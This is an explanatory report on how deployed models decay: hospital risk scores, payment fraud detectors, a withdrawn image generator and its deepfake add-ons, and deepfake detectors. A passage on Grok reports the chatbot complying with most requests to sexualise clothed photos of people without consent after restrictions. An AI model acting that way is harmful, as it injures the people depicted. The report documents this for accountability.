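But the Hong Kong test over time measured only how well the models ranked patients by risk, so the old versions' probabilities may have been wrong. This had already happened with APACHE IV, an American score that Hong Kong's hospitals have used since 2007 to monitor intensive care. APACHE IV ranked the same patients well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but earlier research had found that it overestimated their deaths throughout 2008–2018.

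### A simple correction or a new model

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between level drift and structural drift. In level drift, the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, but the model still gives its inputs the right relative weights. Re-estimating a single number, the baseline risk, corrects this. A score that ranks patients well but overestimates deaths may need only this correction. In structural drift, the weights no longer fit, and somebody has to re-estimate the model.

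To tell which has occurred, researchers fit a straight line relating predicted log odds to actual outcomes. A slope near 1 with an intercept away from zero indicates level drift, while a slope far from 1 suggests that the weights no longer apply.

Liberski and colleagues studied 25,344 admissions to intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. They divided the patients into five equal groups by date, fitted a model to the earlier groups and tested it on the next. The AUROC on unseen groups stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, and the calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last group, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, but 40.5% did. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by about 0.82 would remove most of the error.

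The model continued to perform well even though 22 of the 48 characteristics the researchers examined had associations with death that changed over time. Patients with cancer, for example, had about the same odds of dying as other patients in the first group but less than half the odds in the last, possibly because a regional cancer unit had begun to send more records. Liberski and colleagues think such changes partly cancelled each other out in the full model.

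They conclude that rebuilding was unnecessary over ten years, but their test doesn't quite show this. They refitted the model before each test, so it never predicted more than about three years ahead. A model fitted in 2012 and left alone until 2020 might have drifted in its structure as well.

Structural drift can be severe when an organisation changes how it works. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the centre reorganised its staff, models trained on the earlier period had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38. A score below 0.5 means that callers the models rated more likely to hang up tended to be less likely to do so. No change to the baseline could have fixed this ranking. Adding data on the centre's operations to the inputs of one old model raised its score to 0.715, presumably because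 the model could then account for some of the staffing changes.

### Three surgical models and the gaps between groups

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) uses past operations at US veterans' hospitals to show how much recalibration can do without a new model. Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained three models on 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models through another 1.57 million operations up to 2023.

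Software tracked each model's calibration and raised an alarm when calibration got worse. It then chose the smallest adjustment that would help, from shifting all the predictions together to reshaping the whole calibration curve. Over the ten years it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times, but never rebuilt any of them.

These updates stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, meaning the share of patients placed on the correct side of a fixed threshold, such as a 3.8% risk of death. Only about 1% of patients died, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how many survivors the model leaves unflagged, and the lost accuracy was mostly extra false alarms. The readmission model regained its accuracy but then identified a smaller share of readmissions than when it was new.

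Davis and colleagues also looked for fairness drift, a change over time in the gap in a model's performance between groups of patients. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but the decline was steeper for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened. The readmission model also got worse overall, but its gaps by race stayed stable.

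The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three models that were not updated. Updating returned the gap almost to its original size for readmission, reduced it somewhat for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. In the untouched pneumonia model, the calibration gap narrowed, but only because calibration worsened for men while holding steady for women. Updating improved calibration more for men than for women, so the updated model had a larger gap than the untouched one and was less fair by this measure.

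Women had only 9% of the operations, so software that monitors all patients together mostly monitors men. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so any single gap may be due to chance. Still, the study gives hospitals good reason to check each group separately before and after an update.

### What upkeep costs a hospital

No one seems to have published a measurement of what a hospital spends each year to keep a clinical model current. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, cite their team's 2017 estimate that putting one model into use at one institution costs nearly $220,000, not including maintenance.

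KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that an audit of two models at Stanford took 115 hours over eight to ten months. The audit checked the models' fairness and reliability at one point in time, so it is a poor guide to how many hours upkeep would take each year.

Economic studies tend to assume a figure for maintenance costs or leave them out. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, a British study of alerts on general wards, omits them and suggests that an extra 10% might cover both maintenance and training. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* includes annual audits, software updates and training, but for a system not yet deployed. Staff time is the hardest part to price. Only two of the nine papers in *Implementation costs of hospital-based computerised decision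 support systems*, a systematic review, measured it directly, and the other seven did not clearly explain how they had calculated its cost.

The limited evidence suggests that staff time costs more than computing. The children's hospital model takes five minutes of processor time to retrain, or about an hour a year on a monthly schedule. At the Mayo Clinic, the twice-weekly checks on the palliative care model would take only 9 to 17 hours a year if nothing went wrong. Building the monitoring software, investigating faults, validating new versions and retraining staff would add to those hours.

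Hospitals that do not regularly check their models may not notice when the predictions get worse. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to remind cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who may die soon. During the pandemic, the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the research, told KFF Health News that it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A routine check revealed the problem, but Parikh said that many institutions do not routinely monitor their models.

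Sendak (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee in *Written Testimony* that most American healthcare organisations lack the money, staff and technical infrastructure to adopt safeguards for AI. How quickly a clinical model decays may therefore depend on the hospital's wealth as well as on changes in its patients.

### How the loss depends on the use

A clinical model's half-life depends on what the hospital uses the model for. Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed, and a doctor uses predicted risks to help decide which of two patients is sicker. If the model overstates both risks by the same proportion, the choice is the same. For this purpose, the Hong Kong model trained on 2008 data would have been nearly as useful in 2018 as a new one.

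A bed manager needs an accurate forecast of total admissions. At the children's hospital in 2024, the model that had not been retrained still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.80, but its forecasts would have been off by more than a quarter of the day's admissions. It had lost most of its value for managing beds, and monthly retraining would have preserved that value.

Alerts fall in between. When predicted risks rise for patients in general, as they may have done for the sepsis alert during Covid-19, staff get more false alarms, but the hospital can raise the alert threshold if someone notices the problem.

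Health authorities also use predicted deaths as a benchmark to judge whether a unit's patients do better or worse than expected. In the last group of Polish patients, deaths were 9% below the model's prediction, so an average unit would have looked better than average because the benchmark was out of date.

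## Payment fraud detection against criminals who adapt

Fraudsters adapt to the model they face, so a fraud model should lose its value faster than a clinical one, and some payment companies retrain theirs every day. There is less public evidence of rapid decay than daily retraining would suggest. In the best-known public dataset of card payments, retraining would have preserved only a little of the value that an unchanged model lost.

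### One card payment, from click to chargeback

Suppose someone orders a £300 camera online and pays by card. Software converts the order into features, the numbers that a model takes as inputs. They might include the price, the type of device and how many cards people have used from the same internet address. *How we built it*, from the payment company Stripe, describes a model that assesses more than 1,000 such features in under a tenth of a second.

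The model gives each payment a score, ideally the probability that it is fraudulent, and the shop blocks payments that score above a threshold. A sensible threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a fraud would cost the shop the full £300, and turning away an honest customer would cost it £30 in lost profit. Blocking a payment with fraud probability p is worthwhile if p × 300 is greater than (1 − p) × 30, or when p is above about 9%. The shop therefore needs good calibration as well as good ranking. If a new kind of attack doubles the real risk of payments that score 6% to 12%, the shop will keep approving payments it ought to block.

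A payment below the threshold goes through. The shop can block a payment above it, ask the customer for further proof of identity or send the case to a human investigator. If the shop approves a payment with a stolen card, the card's owner may later notice the payment and dispute it with the bank. The shop then receives a chargeback, a demand to return the money, and usually bears the loss. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, a study from Microsoft, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) write that a chargeback can take weeks or months to arrive.

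Because fraud is rare, many of the payments that even an excellent model blocks are legitimate. Stripe puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and reports that its model wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that comes to about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments blocked. Even if the model caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

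### How blocked fraudsters cause drift

In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at the travel site Booking.com describe the cycle behind adversarial drift in payments. A blocked fraudster is likely to modify the attempt until a version succeeds, and fraudsters then use that version more and the blocked ones less. Investigators eventually notice the new pattern and write a rule to block it until the retrained model can recognise it. The fraudsters then start looking for another method that works.

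A high catch rate also protects less than it seems to, because fraudsters can try repeatedly. If a model has an independent 95% chance of blocking each fraudulent attempt, a fraudster who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a burst of failures is itself suspicious. But one success can be worth far more than one payment. Mao and colleagues write that fraudsters constantly test systems and place many more orders when they find a weakness.

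Fraudsters also change targets quickly. In one of the Microsoft charts, they are concentrating on one product on 1 March and on a different one by 15 April. A chargeback from the first attack could easily arrive after the second had begun.

Honest customers also cause drift. Tax and colleagues mention seasonal shopping, Covid-19 and changes to the website. These tend to alter the data suddenly, whereas fraudsters usually alter it gradually. A marketing campaign can also cause a sudden change by sending many customers to a product they seldom bought before.

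The third source is an update to a model earlier in the chain. Suppose a shop improves the model that checks logins, so that it stops the clumsier fraudsters before they reach the checkout. The payment model then has fewer fraudsters to detect, but they are harder to catch. Its accuracy may fall even though the shop as a whole has become safer.

### Late labels, missing labels and misleading alarms

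The children's hospital in Perth soon knew whether it had admitted each patient, so it could retrain on complete and recent records. A shop has neither complete nor recent records of which payments were fraudulent. Investigators can label a suspicious payment within minutes or hours, but they have time to check only a few and sometimes miss well-hidden fraud. Most of the other labels depend on customers' complaints, so a payment from last week with no chargeback may still be fraudulent, because the victim may not have checked their bank statement yet.

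A shop rarely gets a reliable label for a payment it blocks. Nobody files a chargeback for a purchase that didn't happen, so the shop can't tell whether it stopped a fraud or turned away a legitimate customer unless the customer complains. If it retrains its fraud model only on approved payments, it leaves out the ones the old model scored as riskiest. If it labels every blocked payment as fraud, the new model learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

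One remedy is a control group, a random share of payments that the shop approves whatever their score. Tax and colleagues point out that this deliberately lets some fraud through. It also yields few examples of fraud. If a shop with a million payments a month put 1% of them in a control group, it would learn of about ten frauds a month at Stripe's rate of one fraud in 1,000, after the usual delay.

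When labels arrive late, it is hard to tell that a model needs attention. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), which looks for earlier warnings in Belgian card payments from March to May 2015, notes that researchers mostly diagnose drift by waiting for errors to rise. The alternative is a drift detector, software that monitors the inputs for unusual changes. It may raise a false alarm whenever a shop redesigns its checkout page. It may also miss an attack, because an adversary who learns how the monitoring behaves can mislead it as well as the fraud model, as Sethi and Kantardzic warn. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that many commonly used drift detectors miss some kinds of drift.

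Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. Stripe reported that a design change cut its training time by more than 85%, to under two hours, and Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* describes new models trained and evaluated daily. A bank may prefer to move more slowly. *ChequeMark* (2026), which presents a model for detecting fraudulent business deposits, proposes retraining only with staff approval, when average performance over 30 days falls by more than 5% or important inputs shift. It also warns that frequent retraining can make a model worse.

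### How much performance falls without retraining

Few public measurements show how much worse a payment fraud model gets when nobody retrains it. Payment records are confidential, and a company that published its model's weak periods would inform criminals as well as competitors. Companies tend to publish relative improvements instead. For example, Finextra reports Stripe's statement that an upgrade reduced fraud by over 25% compared with earlier models in early tests, but this figure does not show how far the earlier models had declined.

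The main public source is the IEEE-CIS dataset, which contains about 590,000 online payments made over roughly six months. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained an anomaly detector on the first 60% of the payments and ran it unchanged on the rest, divided into four consecutive periods. The detector looks for unusual payments and doesn't learn from fraud labels.

Its F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first of these periods to 0.20 in the last. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) with recall (the share of frauds that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, fell by 46%.

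Little of this apparent decay came from the lack of retraining. Ozechi also trained a version on each of the four later periods, and their scores fell about as steeply from the first period to the last. They beat the version that was never retrained by less than 10% on either measure. The best F1 score in the first period came from a version trained on the third, so more current training data does not fully explain even this advantage. Part of the fall probably came from a drop in the fraud rate, from 4.3% to 3.8%, which tends to lower both measures even if the detector is no worse at telling fraud from honest payments.

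A random forest, a type of model that did learn from the labels, held up better. Ozechi trained it on the same first 60% and found no statistically significant decline in any later period. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports a similar result from splitting the dataset at its midpoint. The distributions of 190 of the 428 features had shifted, but performance either did not decline or declined inconsistently.

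These results are weak evidence that fraud models last, because the fraudsters in the dataset were trying to get past the defences in use at the time, not the researchers' models. Replaying old records can show how shopping habits and fraud in general changed, but not how fraudsters would adapt to a particular model once they started to probe it. The hospital replays had a related limitation, though it matters less when nobody is trying to defeat the model.

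Mao and colleagues found, in data from live businesses, that a fixed model performed much worse on later payments than on payments from its training period, but they show the loss only in a chart and give no number for it. They measured the value of fresh information at two of Microsoft's business partners, in data that include attacks from November 2016 and April 2017. They compared a model that used only fixed features with one that also received recent fraud rates for each product, email domain and billing country, updated daily.

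With both models set to block 0.5% of honest payments, the model with fresh fraud rates caught 2.2% more fraud at one partner and 12.3% more at the other. When both were set to catch the same amount of fraud, it raised 20% and 31% fewer false alarms. The researchers split the payments into training and test sets at random, so neither model was tested on a period it hadn't seen in training. The gains therefore show that recent information is useful, but they don't measure what a shop would lose by skipping a year of retraining.

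Decay is clearer in other fields with adversaries, such as malware detection. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), models trained on malicious software from July and early August caught 60% to 75% of new samples in October, while models trained on September's data caught more than 95%. In *DRIFT* (2026), models that detect web domains generated by malware got much worse within a year or two, even when trained on data from 2023, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. Payment models may decay this fast when fraudsters target them directly, but no public measurement confirms it.

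### Retrain, alert staff or roll back

When a model seems to be failing, its owner can retrain it, alert staff and wait for more evidence, or return to an earlier version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, November 2026) presents a framework with fixed rules for choosing among these responses.

| Response | Main conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | A drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the new training cases have labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points | 1 |
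| Alert staff | There are signs of drift, but the conditions for retraining are not all met | 0.05 |
| Roll back | A retrained model does worse than the old one in a trial, or the incoming data look corrupted during the trial | 0.2 |

In the trial, the new model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, while the old one runs silently for comparison. The researchers score a policy by counting its correct predictions and subtracting its penalties, which are measured in wrong predictions and scale with the penalty for one retraining. If a retraining counts as 100 wrong predictions, an alert counts as 5 and a rollback as 20.

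The framework was tested on 13 data streams on subjects such as electricity, weather, flights and insects, but none contained payments. When one retraining counted as five errors or fewer, the simpler policies of retraining on a schedule or whenever the drift detector raised an alarm generally did better. On four streams, the framework beat both of these policies and doing nothing, but only when a retraining counted as considerably more errors. On one of the four, it had to count as between 146 and 1,706 errors.

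The framework was good at avoiding premature retraining. On a stream with one artificial, abrupt change, it retrained 60 times before the change over 30 runs, compared with 510 times for a policy of retraining at every alarm. But when each retraining was counted as one error, removing the trial, and the option of rollback with it, improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams, largely because the trial had rejected new models that would have helped.

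These results favour frequent retraining over elaborate checks for a company that can retrain overnight. Retraining costs more at a bank where several departments must approve each new version, so the bank might gain more from the framework. Both would have to adapt the framework first. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that misses every fraud is still right 99.9% of the time, so missed fraud alone could never lower accuracy by the 5 percentage points that trigger retraining. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could change if the two kinds of error had different costs, as they do in payments.

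Labels also arrive late, and the framework has to wait for them before retraining and again in each of the two stages of the trial. If chargebacks take four weeks, a new model can't pass the trial until at least 12 weeks after the drift starts, nearly twice as long as the fraudsters in the Microsoft chart took to change products. Using investigators' decisions as labels would shorten the wait, but only for the payments they review. Rolling back to an earlier model is also risky because fraudsters may already know how to get past it.

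### Fraud losses and the part AI plays in them

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports the latest British figures from UK Finance, the trade body for banks. Payment fraud cost £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, fell by 2% to £343.5 million. The number of cases fell by 17% to 1.64 million, so the average loss per case rose from about £177 to £209.

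Banks stopped another £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the same six months, according to BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%*. If the two sums together represent what criminals attempted, banks stopped about 70% of it by value. That is a large benefit, but it comes from passwords, security codes and human investigators as well as models. The amount stopped may also be overstated if banks count a fraudster's repeated attempts separately.

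Fraud losses on British cards have been fairly stable for years. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) reports losses of £620.6 million in 2019, £592.5 million in 2024 and £594.9 million in 2025. Payments made without presenting the physical card, such as online purchases, accounted for £423.5 million of the 2025 total. Steady losses are consistent with defenders and fraudsters adapting at about the same pace, but they do not show how quickly losses would rise if defenders stopped adapting.

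The growth in 2026 was in authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending money themselves. Losses rose by 22% to £316 million. This fraud is harder for a payment model to recognise because the real account holder makes the payment, often from a familiar device. Two-thirds of these scams begin on technology companies' platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), so banks can't see much of the deception.

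Identity crime is also increasing. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database between January and June, a record for the first half of a year. Account takeovers and identity fraud drove the increase.

AI probably contributes to these scams, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of its share. Sputnik's *英媒：英国民众2026上半年因不法人士利用AI诈骗损失约6.6亿英镑* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a *Financial Times* article, cites UK Finance as saying that fraudsters use AI agents to win victims' trust, send masses of automated messages and make calls. Its headline wrongly attributes all £660 million to AI-assisted fraud. The sum covers every kind of payment fraud, including ordinary theft of card details. Fraudsters also now steal computing time from AI companies, which Stripe says they do by abusing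 free trials or leaving bills unpaid.

### Whether an outdated model still deters

A fraud model that catches little may still be useful if it deters attacks. Suppose a model blocks one kind of attack so reliably that fraudsters stop trying it. A year later, nearly all the remaining fraud is of other kinds, and the model catches only a tenth of it. If a manager switches the model off for that reason, the old attack may return. Measurements on current fraud miss this benefit because deterred attacks don't appear in the data.

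Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to check whether the system still catches them, which suggests that those attacks would be worth using again if the defence lapsed. These retries also limit how long a shop's reputation for catching fraud can protect it, because the model has to block the old attack each time someone retries it. If it fails, fraudsters can exploit the gap within days.

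Deterrence may also move fraud rather than prevent it. Mao and colleagues note that when a merchant adopts a new defence, fraudsters may turn elsewhere. The merchant gains, but other merchants or their customers may lose as much. In the British figures for 2026, unauthorised fraud fell slightly while authorised fraud rose sharply. This is consistent with such a shift but could have other causes, including better tools for deceiving people.

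The size of the effect is unknown, and Tax and colleagues say that little is known about how fraudsters respond to defences at all. A shop could estimate the effect by switching off an old rule for a small random share of payments and counting how often the old attack succeeded, though this would let some fraud through. Until someone does this, it seems prudent to keep old fraud cases in the training data, because a model retrained only on recent payments would see few examples of the attacks its predecessor had deterred and might stop blocking them. This differs from the case of the general hospital in Perth, where old records diluted the newer ones and may have made forecasts worse.

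## An image generator that outlasted its withdrawal, and the detectors built against such tools

Payment companies have to retrain their fraud models because criminals learn to get past them, but an image generator can keep working without maintenance because nobody is trying to outwit it. In 2022, the New York company Runway let anyone download Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Runway deleted its public copy in August 2024, after researchers had linked the model to images of child sexual abuse. Months later, people were still downloading other copies millions of times a month.

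The model clearly outlasted its withdrawal. How much harm it still causes is much less certain, because newer generators make more convincing pictures and many users have moved to them. The programs built to detect fake pictures have held up far worse than the generator.

### Popular without maintenance

The developers trained the model to remove random noise that they had added to captioned pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by the user's description. The model is a file that people can run on a home computer. The developers meant people to use it with a filter that checks each picture for sexual content, but people who run the model themselves can leave the filter out.

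Runway created version 1.5, and another company, Stability AI, paid for the computing power, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Its training images came from LAION-5B, a huge index of links to online images and their captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of these links led to sexual images of children. LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline at once. Eight months later it released a cleaned version and said it had deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

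The cleaned index could help the developers of future models, but it did not change existing models, because training had already set their weights. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the models that could still produce abuse images.

Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still there. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody had actively maintained. Yet people had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in the month before, which made it the most popular image generator on the site. These users had little reason to care about the lack of maintenance, whereas a hospital that left its bed forecasts unmaintained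 for two years would probably have noticed the errors.

### The copies that remained

When Runway's copy disappeared, Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. A spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that Civitai would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse.

The model also remained available on Hugging Face, where it was downloaded more than 3 million times a month around January 2025, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). Runway had already removed its own copy, so these downloads must have come from copies that other people had uploaded. At least one was still there in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes that copy as a mirror of the withdrawn original and states that its uploader has no connection with Runway.

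Monthly downloads may therefore have halved in about five months, but neither figure measures how many people used the model. One program can download the same file many times, and a person with a saved copy doesn't need to download it again. Some users may also have switched to newer models, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the deletion.

Meanwhile, other people had made many add-ons for the old file. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the 30 most downloaded add-on files on Civitai as of January 2025, and at least 22 were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ranking counts lifetime downloads, which favours files for older models. Several of the 30 have explicitly sexual purposes, while others sharpen detail or imitate Chinese ink painting.

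An illustrator who liked the model in 2022 can therefore still use it and do more with it than when it was new. The copying that made the withdrawal ineffective preserved this benefit as well as the harm, which counts against the idea that only harms persist.

### Add-on files for particular people

A general image generator can often draw a film star, whose face appears many times in the training pictures, but not somebody's classmate. With an add-on file, usually called an adapter, it can draw the classmate too. The file contains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model's output towards one person, object or style, without changing the model's own numbers. Making an adapter takes far less computing than training a model, and an ordinary user can do it at home. The file is small enough to send to a friend and works offline.

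Adapters let hobbyists make deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people, without a company's help. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce lifelike pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The tag was applied loosely, and one person it covered had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

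The researchers looked more closely at 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% depicted women. They found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. For ethical reasons they did not run the models and relied on names, tags and descriptions. They could not tell how many pictures people had made with the models or what share were sexual. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its own pages, so creators had a reason to leave such purposes out of their descriptions.

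Wagner and Cetinic collected their own data from Civitai and found a similar total, 33,804 adapters flagged as depicting real people. They then kept only the people whom several language models could identify consistently and merged the adapters that showed the same person, which left 8,243 individuals. This method can identify only people with some public record, so it would miss a private person whose former partner had made an adapter.

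The share of this activity that depended on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was probably already shrinking. In August 2024, the month Runway deleted its copy, Black Forest Labs released Flux, a more capable open-weight generator. By the end of the year, users had downloaded Flux deepfake models from Civitai about 722,000 times, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Stable Diffusion deepfake models in the same sample had 759,000 downloads, accumulated over about two years and across several versions. The old model's marginal risk falls when a better tool is free to download, but the old file still works as well as ever, and the people depicted are no better off.

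In 2025, Civitai banned all deepfake models of real people, giving regulatory compliance as its main reason. Wagner and Cetinic cite an investigation which found that about 5,000 of the models had since moved to Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without the subject's consent. That is roughly 15% of the number Civitai had hosted in January. If none of the others reappeared in public, the ban put most of them out of easy reach, but it probably achieved less, since some may have moved to places where nobody looked and the ban did not affect files that people had already downloaded.

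### Counting AI-made abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. (The foundation's first count, which it gave in January 2026, was 3,440.)

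These figures show that such material is spreading and that realistic video, which was very rare in 2024, has become more common. They are poor evidence about Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it makes still pictures and other tools probably account for most of the increase in videos. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that the foundation's analysts attribute the rise to better video tools and to more offenders using them. A wider search would also raise the count, even if offenders made no more material than before.

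The counts also miss a lot, because offenders can make images on their own computers and exchange them through encrypted services that the foundation can't see into. The foundation therefore describes what it observes as a partial view. The unseen part may have grown faster or slower than the rest. Some files carry a record of the software used, so investigators could in principle count images by the model that made them, but offenders can remove that record.

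The report has better evidence on why this group prefers released models, which can run offline. Offenders on some forums warn each other that hosted services might keep records and identify them, and some forums ban users who try such services. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models for download, some of which offenders had trained to imitate known victims. The foundation has also found free adapters based on images of a woman who was abused as a young child and is now in her twenties, and neither she nor the foundation can withdraw the adapters.

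### Grok, which its owner could change

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also works inside Musk's social network, X. Unlike Stable Diffusion 1.5, Grok is a hosted model, so xAI could still restrict it after release.

Around the end of 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, which covered only images of women.

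On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. On 14 January, xAI announced that it would block all X users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It also said it would block such requests in places where the images were illegal, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* describes. The subscriber limit and the editing block came 11 and 16 days after the start of the period the centre studied.

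The restrictions only partly worked. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok's public account on X no longer produced images in the same numbers, but the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so a more effective block was technically possible.

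Other checks also found gaps. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's mid-January analysis, which found that most of the user-made content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted such images. Hosting existing images is a separate failure from generating new ones, and arguably easier to fix, since xAI could delete the files.

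None of these tests measured how many images people made after the restrictions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But the partial block reached every user of the public account within about two weeks, while Runway's deletion changed nothing for anyone with a copy. The owner of a hosted model can stop a harm but may need outside pressure to do so, and that pressure can be slow. Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October 2026, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

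Restricting a hosted service also has limited effect on the most determined offenders if they already avoid such services. It probably does more to stop people who would type one sentence to make a degrading picture of a colleague but would not install software to do it.

### Detectors that fail on newer fakes

Deepfake detectors have the same weakness as fraud models. They learn from known fakes, and new generators leave different traces. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) measured how well detectors identify fakes that people had come across in real life.

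The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Most came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspicious media. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Seven people labelled each item as real, fake or unknown by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation, and the researchers left out the unknowns. The head of the team rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with fewer than 10% of those labels, so the researchers expect a good detector to be at least 90% accurate.

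They ran nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, first as published and then after retraining on 60% of the new data. They tested the retrained versions on the remaining 40%. They also tested 22 commercial detectors. In the table, the first three columns of figures are average AUROCs for each medium's three open-source detectors, and the last is the AUROC of the best commercial one.

| Medium | Original tests | Fakes from 2024 | After retraining | Best commercial detector |
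|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

On the real cases, the published detectors did little better than chance. The paper's summary gives the fall in performance on video as 50%, but its detailed results imply about 41%. Retraining restored most of the lost performance on audio but much less on images, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from. The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images, all short of the 90% target. The audio figure may be too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

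The fall can't all be attributed to decay, because the test material also changed. The original tests used tidy academic collections, often with a single centred face or only English speech. People sent TrueMedia.org the items they couldn't judge, with captions over the picture or music behind the voice. A detector that fails on these in 2024 might have failed on similar ones in 2020, much as the first version of the sepsis alert was weak from the start.

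One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of new generators. Two of the published video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, than on other videos. Retraining the detectors on data that included such videos shrank the gap to about 5%. This suggests that they had become less accurate because a new kind of generator had arrived. Released models explain only part of the decline, though, since the researchers' example of a video diffusion model is OpenAI's Sora, which was a hosted service.

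Forgers with a released generator can also make as many versions of a fake as they like in private and publish only one that a public detector misses. Chandra and colleagues were worried enough about this to restrict their dataset to people who could show that they work on detection or at a research institution. They also warn that the dataset may soon be out of date.

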